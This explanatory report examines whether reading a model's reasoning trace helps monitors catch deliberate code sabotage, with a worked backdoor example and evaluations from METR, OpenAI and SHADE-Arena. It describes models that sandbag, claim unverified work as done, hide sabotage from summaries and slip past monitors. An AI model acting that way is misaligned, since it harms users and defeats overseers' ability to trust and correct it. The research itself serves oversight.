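# Reading a model's reasoning to detect deliberate code sabotage and backdoors

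## What a sabotage monitor sees and how it is scored

AI models now write a large amount of software, often as agents, which take a request, edit files, run commands and test the result with little supervision. Code sabotage is a deliberate fault in code that otherwise does what the user asked for. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an agent could come to act against its user, including poisoned training data, malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads, and training that rewarded cheating.

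People cannot read everything these agents produce, so developers have a second model, the monitor, read it and score how suspicious it looks. People then investigate the cases with high scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes monitoring of everything the model does with tools, both inside the company and when customers use it.

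Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it along with the code. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. The reasoning may reveal a plan that isn't apparent from the code, but it may also offer an innocent explanation for code that the monitor should have flagged.

### A fault that passes its tests

Suppose a courier company asks for a function that prices parcels: two euros, plus one euro for every 500 grams or part of 500 grams. A model delivers this:

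```python
def parcel_price(grams):
    if grams == 7300:
        return 2
    return 2 + (grams + 499) // 500
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so the last line rounds the weight up to the next 500 grams. In the company's tests, the function correctly returns 3, 3, 4 and 22 euros for parcels of 1, 500, 501 and 10,000 grams. A parcel of 7,300 grams should cost 17 euros, but the function charges 2. A test would catch this error only if it used that weight.

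This is a backdoor in miniature. A backdoor is sabotage that stays inactive until a particular input or condition occurs, here the number 7,300.

Other sabotage has no such trigger and can be harder to recognise. If the function's whole body is replaced with `return 3 + grams // 500`, the price is right for every weight except exact multiples of 500 grams, which cost a euro too much. Programmers often make this mistake. The line would be the same whether the error was accidental or deliberate, so a reader has to look at how the line came to be written to tell which it was.

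### The reasoning trace, raw and summarised

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out an answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains on his blog that the model writes this text into a scratchpad in the same response as the answer, and special markers let the surrounding software separate the two. Comments in the code and the closing message to the user are part of the output, not the trace.

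Outsiders often cannot see the raw trace. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, can read it, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the models OpenAI hosts do not offer it for now. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the British AI Security Institute's testing software, says that providers make full or summarised traces available in some cases. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for withholding raw traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

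A monitor that reads only a summary of the model's reasoning can miss sabotage that the raw trace would reveal. A hypothetical raw trace for the parcel function might include the sentence "the tests cover only four weights, so a special case at 7300 will go unnoticed". A fair summary of the same trace might read "wrote the pricing rule and checked it against the tests". The summary contains nothing false, but it leaves out the sentence that shows the intent to sabotage.

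This complicates the published comparisons. In the experiments for *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had raw traces from OpenAI's GPT-5 but only summaries from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to the reasoning helped monitors much more with GPT-5 than with Claude. The summaries may explain the gap, but METR also notes that monitors caught Claude very often without any reasoning, which left less room for improvement. A developer can run its monitor on raw traces, while its customers may have only summaries, so a gain the developer measures may not carry over to them.

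### How an instructed-sabotage experiment runs

There are hardly any natural cases of sabotage on record, so researchers cannot evaluate a monitor by counting how many it catches. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with the top grade for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, that grade has only come up in false positives or synthetic tests. Experimenters therefore instruct a model to commit sabotage so that they can measure detection. How well this instructed sabotage predicts uninstructed sabotage is disputed.

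An experiment starts with a main task that an agent could be given in ordinary work. OpenAI takes its employees' unfinished sessions with Codex, its coding agent, then restores the files and rebuilds the surrounding company services in an isolated environment. METR's six main tasks range from looking up an election result on Wikipedia to completing an exercise from a machine-learning course. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has much the same design but uses office work rather than programming, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference. A successful attempt takes about 25 turns.

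In some runs the agent also receives a side task and is told to hide it from the monitor. OpenAI's side tasks include disabling monitoring and deploying an unapproved version of a model. OpenAI runs them both with step-by-step directions and with the agent having to work out the steps itself, which helps separate skill at hiding from skill at planning. Several of METR's nine side tasks are harmless, such as copying a line of text into a particular file. In those runs, hiding the side task is used as a proxy for hiding a harmful one.

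Models sometimes refuse to carry out sabotage. In METR's experiments, OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused to install a software package with a known severe vulnerability. To reduce refusals, Kutasov and colleagues tell their agents, but not the monitor, that the environment is a mock one.

In the remaining runs, the agent gets only the main task. These honest runs matter as much as the sabotaged ones, because without them nobody could tell a monitor that can recognize sabotage from one that flags every run.

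Before the monitor reads a run, the experimenters delete the side-task instruction from the transcript. They also don't tell the monitor which side task to look for. The agent may still repeat the instruction in its trace, which is one reason to be careful when using these tests to make predictions. METR asks the monitor whether the agent pursued anything other than its assigned task and lists examples, including backdoors that the task did not call for. The monitor reads the whole transcript and returns a suspicion score, which is a probability between 0 and 1 in METR's case and a number from 0 to 100 in SHADE-Arena.

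Each run also needs a ground-truth label, sabotaged or honest, and the label must not depend on the reasoning trace. Labelling runs by reading their traces would make the traces look more useful than they are, because a sabotaged run with an innocent-looking trace would count as honest. A monitor that reads traces would then agree with the labels almost by construction, while a monitor that reads only code would have its correct flags on such runs scored as false alarms.

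The remedy is to check effects. The experimenters would run the parcel function on 7,300 and compare the result with 17. OpenAI's rebuilt services track their own state, which a program inspects to see whether, for example, the agent switched monitoring off. Kutasov and colleagues also use automatic checks, but some of their tasks are too loosely defined for a simple program, so a language model judges those using precise guidance. An effect alone does not establish intent, because an accidental bug can also return the wrong price. For that, the experimenters rely on knowing in which runs they gave the instruction.

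Labels are less reliable when researchers assign them to existing runs. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent runs sorted by behaviour, includes 8,229 runs that METR believed to be benign but had not checked thoroughly. METR estimates that 6% of these runs are mislabelled. If someone used them as the honest comparison, a flawless monitor would appear to raise false alarms on about 6% of them, which is more than the false-alarm rate allowed in any of the experiments described here. METR reports its monitoring results only on the runs it reviewed.

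The figures also depend on how a study treats runs in which the agent was given the side task but failed at it, since these may contain little for the monitor to catch. Kutasov and colleagues exclude failed side tasks when they compare monitors, while METR gives results both with and without them. Headline numbers often reflect both the agent's competence and the monitor's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% as a saboteur in SHADE-Arena, but a run counted as a success only if the agent finished the main task, finished the side task and stayed below the monitor's threshold. The monitor did not necessarily catch the other 73%. The strongest agents evaded it about half the time, and many of their runs failed because they made mistakes in the tasks themselves.

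### Three monitors

Experimenters can show the same run to three monitors that differ only in what they see.

| Monitor | Task | Reasoning trace | Code and actions | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-only | yes | no | yes | action-only |
| Reasoning-only | yes | yes | no | CoT-only |
| Full-view | yes | yes | yes | full-context, CoT+action |

Monitors labeled "action-only" vary in what they see. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the action-only monitor as seeing only the agent's tool calls, meaning its edits and commands, but add that some versions also see the tools' output. OpenAI's version also sees the tools' output and the agent's messages to the user.

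A code-only monitor may therefore still read a fair amount of prose by the suspected model, and with older models this prose could be enough to reveal a hidden task. In one of METR's runs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote in its visible output that it would camouflage the hidden task as part of the assigned one. Models of that generation have no separate reasoning trace, so every monitor sees everything they write. METR acknowledges that this puts them at a disadvantage in comparisons with models whose reasoning the monitor cannot see.

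The reasoning-only monitor is mainly useful for measuring how much the trace reveals without the code. It lacks context that matters for a verdict. OpenAI found runs in which the agent relied on the user's approval for an action, but the approval came in a later message that the reasoning-only monitor was not given. OpenAI uses the full view for its production monitoring.

The quantity in dispute is uplift, the gain in detection from adding the reasoning trace to what a code-only monitor sees. It equals the full-view monitor's catch rate minus the code-only monitor's, and the reasoning-only monitor's catch rate can't substitute for either. Suppose the code-only and reasoning-only monitors each catch 50 of 100 sabotaged runs. The trace may add nothing if they catch the same 50, but if the two sets don't overlap, a monitor that used both sources perfectly would catch all 100. If the traces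 contain plausible excuses that lower the full-view monitor's scores, it may catch fewer than 50, making uplift negative.

Averages can hide that last possibility. Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish results for all three monitors, to report gains and losses by type of threat as well as overall, and to include a test scenario with biased reasoning in the trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but their tasks, conditions and measures differ too much to compare the companies directly.

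### From suspicion scores to catch rates

A score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and flags every run that scores above it. The catch rate is the share of sabotaged runs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. Write x for the task, v for whatever part of the run the monitor sees, and y for the hidden label, with y = 1 for sabotage and y = 0 for honest work. The monitor M computes a score s = M(x, v). For a threshold q,

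catch rate = Pr(s > q | y = 1)

false alarm rate = Pr(s > q | y = 0)

Ben-Levi and colleagues aim for the monitor with the highest catch rate whose false alarm rate does not exceed α, the highest rate that the human reviewers can tolerate. They use honest runs to set q so that the monitor stays within this limit.

The threshold has to come from honest runs because the scores mean little by themselves. When Claude 3.6 Sonnet acts as monitor in SHADE-Arena, a threshold of 80 out of 100 gives a false alarm rate of about 1% for most agents. In METR's experiments, one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor had a threshold of 0.12 for a 5% false alarm rate, so a run would have counted as caught if the monitor assigned it a 13% probability of misconduct.

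A catch rate is almost meaningless without a false alarm rate. A monitor that flags every run has a catch rate of 100%, and lowering any monitor's threshold moves its catch rate toward that figure. This matters especially for uplift, since a trace changes the scores of honest runs as well as sabotaged ones. Honest reasoning contains many discarded ideas and temporary shortcuts. In one set of OpenAI's tests, on coding tasks with no legitimate solution, innocent traces from the older model GPT-5.6 Sol looked suspicious to the monitor because they described hacks the model had tried and then reverted.

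Suppose that, with a cut-off of 50, a code-only monitor catches 40% of sabotage at a false alarm rate of 1%, and a full-view monitor catches 70% at a false alarm rate of 8%. Some of the 30-point difference may come from better evidence, and some from a general rise in scores. To find out how much comes from better evidence, the experimenters have to compare the monitors at the same false alarm rate rather than the same cut-off. They raise the full-view monitor's cut-off until it also flags only 1% of honest runs, then subtract the code-only monitor's 40% from the percentage of sabotage the full-view monitor still catches.

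Estimating a low false alarm rate takes many honest runs. METR chose a 5% limit because a stricter one would have needed more honest runs than it had. At 5%, the six highest-scoring runs out of 120 determine the threshold, and a different six could have moved it substantially. At 1%, it would take 600 honest runs for the threshold to depend on even six of them. METR's confidence intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide with the threshold held fixed, but some widened to about 50 points once METR allowed for uncertainty in the threshold. Intervals that wide are too imprecise to support most claims about uplift.

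The scoring of overlong transcripts can also bias the comparison. METR gives a score of zero to any transcript too long for the monitor to process. Reasoning traces make transcripts longer, so this rule penalizes monitors that read them, and most of the failures occurred on runs with visible reasoning. The effect was considerable for older monitors with short context windows. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, failed this way on 23% of runs.

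Some researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC) instead of choosing a threshold. The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, with ties counted as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

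The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, though nobody would run a monitor at most of them. Two hypothetical monitors could both have an area of 0.80 but catch very different shares of sabotage at a false alarm rate of 1%. The first scores 60% of sabotaged runs above every honest run and cannot tell the rest from honest work, so it catches about 60% of sabotage. The second spreads all sabotaged runs evenly among the 40% of honest runs that look most suspicious, so it catches 2.5%. The best monitor in SHADE-Arena, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area of 0.87, but Kutasov and colleagues calculate that catching 80% of the sabotage with it would mean flagging over 20% of honest runs.

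OpenAI summarises its tests with another measure, g-mean², which multiplies the catch rate by the share of honest runs that the monitor does not flag (the product is the square of their geometric mean). A monitor that catches 70% with 1% false alarms scores 0.70 × 0.99, or 0.69. One that catches 90% with 20% false alarms scores higher, at 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. Which monitor is preferable depends on how common sabotage is, which neither g-mean² nor the area under the curve takes into account.

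### What reaches the reviewers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company receives 10,000 code submissions from its agents, and 10 of them contain sabotage. Its code-only monitor catches 40% of sabotage, its full-view monitor catches 70%, and both have a false alarm rate of 1%. Each monitor therefore flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest submissions.

| | Code-only | Full-view |
|---|---|---|
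| Sabotaged submissions flagged | 4 | 7 |
| Honest submissions flagged | about 100 | about 100 |
| Total flags | about 104 | about 107 |
| Share of flags that are real | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Sabotaged submissions missed | 6 | 3 |

With the code-only monitor, reviewers find one real case in every 26 flags. With the full-view monitor, they find one in about 15. This is a large improvement for little extra review work, since the full-view monitor catches three more planted faults and raises only three more flags. But the reviewers' daily experience hardly changes, because more than nine in ten flags are still false.

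People regularly misread figures like these because "false alarm rate" sounds like the share of alarms that are false. It is the share of honest cases that set off an alarm, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines it for systems that detect computer intrusions. Here that rate is 1%, while the share of alarms that are false is 96% or 93%. If c is the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, meaning the share of all submissions that contain sabotage, then

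share of flags that are real = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, honest submissions dominate the sum. Stefan Axelsson made a related point about computer security in 2000, arguing that useful intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and finds that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low the rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models trained to spot malicious commands. The models produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, and the researchers only later traced them to the base rate. They chose to accept the false positives and have analysts sift the results, because a stricter setting risked missing real attacks.

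Reviewing the flagged cases by hand is slow. Kutasov and colleagues had people judge 32 SHADE-Arena transcripts with no time limit, and each transcript took 103 minutes on average. At that pace, reviewing the example's 104 flags from the code-only monitor would take about 179 hours, or 45 for each real case. The full-view monitor's 107 flags would take about 184 hours, or 26 for each real case. Reviewers would probably also dismiss some of the real cases, since the human judges reached an area under the curve of only 0.65, below the best AI monitors. People who review code in their own company's systems may well do better than annotators working with an unfamiliar office simulation, but they could still find at most 4 real cases with the code-only monitor and 7 with the full-view one.

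A company could also use the trace to reduce reviewers' work instead of catching more sabotage. Suppose the full-view monitor still catches 40% when its threshold is strict enough for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Reviewers then get about 14 flags, 4 of them real, and find the same amount of sabotage in less than a seventh of the time they would need with the code-only monitor at 1%. Uplift measured at a single false alarm rate doesn't show whether this is possible, which is a good reason to publish catch rates at several.

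The value of the extra catches depends on what the company wants to know. If all 10 faults came from one model and the monitor's detections were independent, the code-only monitor would flag at least one fault with probability above 99%, and one confirmed case might be enough to withdraw the model. The true probability would be lower, however, because a monitor that misses one fault tends to miss others disguised the same way. If a single fault can do serious harm, the six the monitor misses matter more than the four it catches.

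Large deployments need far stricter thresholds than most experiments use. In a simulation on 54,218 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, the company's monitor gave one of its two highest severity grades to 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, or 0.063%. A 5% false alarm rate on as many honest tasks would produce about 2,700 flags. OpenAI's production system sorts alerts by priority and pages the security team only for the highest. To test a monitor's catch rate at a false alarm rate near 0.06%, an experiment would need about 10,000 honest runs to have even six above the threshold, far more than the 120 METR had.

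## The case for letting the monitor read the reasoning

Suppose two models both write `return 3 + grams // 500` for the courier's parcel function, one by mistake and the other on purpose. A monitor that sees only the code has to give both the same score, so it can't flag the sabotage without also flagging the honest mistake. People who want the monitor to read the reasoning expect the two traces to differ, because a model that meant to overcharge customers probably had to work out which error would pass the tests, and it may have done so in writing.

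OpenAI makes a similar argument in the GPT-6 Astra system card. It expects highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag them without reading the model's reasoning. Subtle misbehaviour that resembles an honest mistake is harder to detect. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. If a model does poor work on AI safety research, a monitor cannot tell from its actions alone whether it was incapable or holding back.

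Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much one revealing sentence could be worth. Write c for the code and r for the trace, with y = 1 for sabotage and y = 0 for honest work as before. Then

odds of sabotage given c and r = prior odds × [Pr(c | y = 1) / Pr(c | y = 0)] × [Pr(r | c, y = 1) / Pr(r | c, y = 0)]

Suppose one submission in 1,000 contains sabotage, and the faulty line appears ten times as often in sabotaged submissions as in honest ones. Seeing the line raises the odds of sabotage from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, so the line is still almost certainly a mistake. Suppose also that half of all saboteurs write down a plan to overcharge customers, while one honest trace in 10,000 contains text that reads like one. Finding the plan as well multiplies those odds by 5,000, which raises the probability of sabotage to 98%.

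These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often honest models' traces look incriminating. If one in 100 did, the same sentence would raise the probability of sabotage to only 33%. Reading the reasoning can also help a saboteur that leaves its plan out of the trace, because in the first version of the example an innocent-looking trace halves the odds of sabotage.

### Why a plan might appear in the trace

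*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by Tomek Korbak and 40 colleagues, explains why a saboteur could write its plan where a monitor can read it. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes whatever led to a highly rewarded answer more likely in future. The reward depends on the final answer, so training affects the reasoning trace only indirectly, through the trace's contribution to that answer.

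Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. Neither is graded directly. If training penalises answers that show an intent to misbehave, the model learns to keep the intent out of its answers, but it may remain in the activations and the trace. Unlike the activations, the trace is something people can read. In the parcel example, a trainer who penalised suspicious special cases might get code without them, but would not have penalised the reasoning that led to a subtler fault.

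The argument depends on developers not putting training pressure on the trace. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the trace encourages models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. A developer that trained a model against its own monitor's verdicts could end up with a model that still sabotages code but no longer reveals it in the trace. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's trace, although Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there.

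Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who also worked on the 2025 paper, apply the argument to policy in *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026). According to Davies and Bearman, they want developers to preserve architectures with transparent reasoning, through voluntary commitments or possibly regulation. They also want closer scrutiny of training practices that could make reasoning opaque. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model had not become harder to monitor.

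Preserving the reasoning trace is worth the trouble only if it helps monitors. Davies and Bearman describe a chain of five conditions, the last of which concerns this usefulness. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation the model performed. A monitor must then be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from actions alone. If the advantage over actions shrinks, they think developers should reconsider how much to prioritise the trace. Supporters of monitoring the reasoning therefore need evidence that the trace improves detection, as well as examples of revealing traces.

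### Traces that gave a model away

Some of the examples come from ordinary use. OpenAI's June 2026 preview of the GPT-5.6 system card describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation, though the model knew it had not. Its script assigned the known target value instead of obtaining it from the integral. Someone reading the script could have found the fault, but might have taken it for a forgotten placeholder. OpenAI judges misalignment in this kind of traffic by reading the trace, which can show whether the model knew its claim was false.

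The UK AI Security Institute's tests of the same model bear more directly on sabotage. Forkast, a news site, reports that the institute found monitors that saw only the model's actions significantly less reliable than monitors that used its reasoning. In 76% of "active sabotage continuations", apparently runs in which the model carried on with sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. It also called some strategies cheating in its trace, but in summaries for the user it played them down or left them out. These findings suggest that the trace contains evidence the user never sees. But the 76% figure is not a catch rate, and a monitor might have caught many of the same runs from the model's actions.

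OpenAI has also tested sandbagging, where actions reveal very little because a model that answers wrongly on purpose gives the same answer that an ignorant model might give. It instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then looked at the questions a model had answered correctly without the instruction and incorrectly with it.

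A reasoning-only monitor built to look for sandbagging caught nearly 100% of these cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI told the model to evade detection. With Astra under the same instruction, it caught less than 11%. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is probably the best demonstration of what a trace can add when the output is uninformative, though OpenAI's text does not give the false alarm rate. The monitor also has to look for the right behavior. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, given the full run, caught almost none of the sandbagging on these questions by either model.

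Davies and Bearman also mention the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its trace-reading monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. That may be true, but a monitor watching only the agents' actions might have caught them too, so the incident is weak evidence of uplift.

### What METR measured

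METR's January 2026 evaluation compares the catch rates of monitors with and without access to reasoning. The figures below cover runs in which the agent succeeded at its hidden side task, with each threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. METR calculated each monitor's catch rate, then averaged across monitors.

| Agent | Form of reasoning shown | Catch rate without reasoning | Catch rate with reasoning | Uplift |
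|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Raw trace | 52% | 80% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

METR has corrected these figures twice. It originally reported that reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 from 39% to 92%, changed this to 30% and 88% a few days later, and changed it again to the current figures in July. The summary at the top of its page still gives the uplift as more than 50 points, so anyone who quotes the summary will report nearly twice the corrected effect.

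The correction also weakens METR's suggestion that monitors already caught Claude too often for its reasoning to add much. Monitors caught Claude 72% of the time without its reasoning, which left room to gain 28 points, as many as they gained with GPT-5. Reading the reasoning eliminated about 58% of the misses with GPT-5 and 21% with Claude. Limited room for improvement therefore looks like an incomplete explanation, and the use of summaries of Claude's reasoning becomes a more plausible one. METR cautions that the two agents' figures are not directly comparable because they cover different selections of runs.

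Even the 28-point figure may not measure only what the trace adds. Because of data-retention rules, METR could run agents with visible reasoning on only some of its main tasks. At OpenAI's request, it also used only OpenAI models to monitor transcripts from the endpoint that exposes GPT-5's reasoning. If the comparison without reasoning covered other tasks or monitors, some of the difference would come from those. The ideal experiment would give the same monitor the same run twice, once with the trace removed.

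A bigger problem is that most of the side tasks are not code sabotage. They include counting the odd numbers in a short list, looking up who was Speaker of the House on a certain date, and solving a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. Installing a package with a severe vulnerability comes about as close as any of them to planting a fault in software. When the agent can solve the side task by reasoning alone, the trace may contain nearly all the evidence, while the actions show only a number written to a file. METR found that GPT-5 as a monitor tended to fail on these runs, and doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to catch them. With sabotaged code, the fault is in the code for the monitor to find, so the trace could well add less.

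However, the monitors' mistakes show that seeing the evidence is often not enough. METR found that weak monitors sometimes overlooked suspicious behaviour altogether, but most monitors could recount what had happened in a run. Monitors fairly often noticed behaviour unrelated to the assigned task and then decided it was harmless. For example, GPT-4o noticed an agent downloading and running a vulnerability scanner, but reasoned that this could be part of the agent's assigned task of extracting a secret from another model.

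Stronger monitors made this kind of mistake too. In one run, the agent's side task was to write a particular phrase to a notes file, and it kept checking that the phrase was there. Without access to the agent's reasoning, GPT-5 at high effort put the probability of misconduct at 0.03 and described the notes as harmless record-keeping. METR thinks a human would have found the behaviour suspicious. A statement of purpose should help most in cases like this, because the monitor already has a record of the action and lacks only the reason for it.

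METR's results also suggest that judging actions alone may get harder as agents improve. METR compared the models' time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. When monitors could not see the reasoning, an agent was more likely to complete its side task undetected if its time horizon was long relative to the monitor's. This is a problem for a company that wants to use a small, cheap model to monitor its best one. If the best model writes out its intentions, a weaker monitor might still recognise them. But METR had less data on monitors that could see the reasoning and found a more complicated pattern for them, so its results do not establish that reading the reasoning solves this problem.

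METR also didn't try especially hard to get the agents to conceal their reasoning. It describes the work as early and the task set as very small. The uplift for GPT-5 is best read as an estimate for an agent that hides its side task in its actions but takes little care to hide it in its reasoning.

### OpenAI's averages and its sabotage test

OpenAI started reporting uplift in March 2026, with the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card. Davies and Bearman say this was the first time any developer did so in a standard model release. They list OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card among the later cards that also report it.

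OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 that monitors with access to the reasoning did "substantially better" than those limited to actions, and it reached the same conclusion with Astra. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking in the GPT-5.6 preview and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning effort, for Astra. Both comparisons use g-mean², and OpenAI plots the averages against trace length without stating the values in the text.

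Those averages combine very different questions. In some tests, OpenAI plants a hint and asks the monitor whether it influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, such as a math problem with few possible solutions. In a third group, the monitor judges a property of the outcome, such as whether a coding agent tried to cheat. The tests OpenAI added for GPT-5.6 include checks for whether a model asks for unnecessary confirmation and whether it promises to keep working in the background when it has no way to do so.

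Some of these tests are more relevant to sabotage than others. One checks whether a coding agent destroys a user's changes to the workspace, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's traces described planned deletions more explicitly than its predecessor's. The Astra average also includes tasks from SHADE-Arena, the office simulation with hidden side tasks. But others test whether a hint influenced an answer, which is largely a question about the reasoning, so a monitor without the trace is at a disadvantage. The average is evidence that traces are informative about models in general, but it doesn't measure how many more planted faults a code reviewer would find by reading them.

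The trace can also leave out the incriminating part. In tests where its tools did not work, GPT-5.6 Sol often planned in its trace to be open about the failure, then presented unverified work as finished in its final response. OpenAI notes that a reasoning-only monitor could not see that response. Examples like this are a reason to show the monitor the whole run rather than either part alone.

Reading the trace appears to help less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports a higher average for the action-only monitor and a lower one for the full-view monitor across most lengths, so the gap must have narrowed over much of the range. Part of the action-only improvement came from the office simulation, where Astra scored as easier to monitor because it was worse at hiding the confidential figures it had taken.

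OpenAI's test of sabotage within its own codebase is much closer to this report's question, although its side tasks involve tampering with company services more than planting faults in the requested code. The monitors that could see the actions did significantly better in this test than the reasoning-only monitor, but the reasoning-only monitor was well ahead of the action-only one in the averages over mixed tasks. Those averages are therefore a poor guide even to whether the reasoning or the actions are more useful for catching sabotage.

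This reversal doesn't mean that the uplift was zero or negative, and OpenAI's text gives no figure for it. A full-view monitor designed for this test caught almost all successful sabotage. OpenAI had tuned that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so it's hard to estimate from this result how much work reviewers would have.

The reasoning trace may contribute little to a full-view monitor's near-perfect results. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra attacked a decoy server as instructed, and the full-view monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI found this unsurprising because the actions were so incriminating. To show that reading the reasoning improves detection, a test must include sabotage that a code-only monitor sometimes misses.

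### Why nobody can rank the companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish comparisons. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's September 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5 compare monitoring on SHADE-Arena with and without access to the reasoning. Davies and Bearman also cite the Claude Sonnet 5.5 card, from the same month, for Anthropic's scores on uplift. SHADE-Arena consists of office work, so its results are evidence about hidden side tasks in general and only indirectly about code.

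Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results for action-only, reasoning-only and combined monitors. Davies and Bearman note that the company's detection tests include software environments and a version of its internal codebase. These sound closer to code sabotage than Anthropic's office tasks do, but Davies and Bearman do not break down the uplift by test. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but still describes its reasoning as legible and informative.

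Davies and Bearman note that differences between the three companies' tests limit comparisons of whose traces help most. The choice of measure can also make a large difference on its own. Suppose, as before, that the code-only monitor catches 40% of sabotage with 1% false alarms, and the full-view monitor catches 70% with 8%. Suppose also that the agent completes both its main and side tasks in 40% of attempts, and that each monitor's catch rate is the same in those runs.

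| Measure | Code-only | Full-view | Apparent benefit of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| g-mean² | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Attempts that succeed unnoticed | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

The last row follows the original SHADE-Arena scoring. An incompetent saboteur leaves less undetected sabotage to catch by reading the trace, so the benefit looks smaller even though the monitor is equally good. A company reporting 12 points on this measure could have more revealing traces than a competitor reporting 0.25 on g-mean². None of the three rows compares the monitors at the same false alarm rate.

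Davies and Bearman's audit rated how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose on five indicators of whether monitoring the reasoning still works. All three companies received a full mark for uplift and a partial mark for the other four indicators, including detection and faithfulness. The full mark reflects disclosure and does not certify that the uplift figures are sound. A partial mark typically means that a company covers a single domain or method, publishes only in a research paper, or gives summaries instead of raw data.

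Most of the published evidence is also self-reported. The same company usually trains the model, chooses the tasks, runs the monitor and decides which results to publish. Davies and Bearman point out that the disclosures are voluntary and rest mainly on private evaluations, which outsiders would struggle to replicate. When they scored possible indicators from 1 to 5, they gave uplift a 5 for informativeness and a 2 for how easily a third party could verify it. They recommend repeating their audit with deeper access, through evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation.

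METR and UK AISI provide some outside evidence, but they depend on developers for access. OpenAI gave METR GPT-5's raw traces. UK AISI tested Astra before its release but, according to OpenAI's system card, could not complete its agentic tests of how well monitors work on the model. UK AISI had intended to use summaries of the model's reasoning for its own monitoring, but up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

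## The case for judging the code alone

UK AISI's missing summaries would not have affected a monitor that judged Astra only by its actions. A code-only monitor needs nothing from the company that trained the model that wrote the code, so anyone who has the code can run one. An open-source maintainer who receives a change from a stranger usually has no reasoning trace to read, whether a person or a model wrote the change. A company inspecting software it bought three years ago usually has none either.

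Wider access to traces would not help most of these people. Davies and Bearman want developers to open raw traces only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Someone who just wants to check a function an agent wrote would not qualify.

This is a good reason to build code-only monitors, but a developer with access to the trace has reason to withhold it from its own monitor only if the trace would make the monitor's judgement worse.

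### Why an independent reading might be better

The code determines what the program does. The courier's parcel function charges 2 euros for 7,300 grams regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning, and a reviewer can confirm this without trusting anyone. The reasoning trace was written by the model under suspicion, and if that model is hiding something, it may have written the trace with the monitor in mind.

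In theory, the risk that a model's reasoning contains self-serving statements isn't enough to justify withholding it from a monitor. A monitor that weighed evidence perfectly would discount such statements, and reading them would never make it perform worse on average. The argument for judging the code alone therefore holds only if monitors are too trusting.

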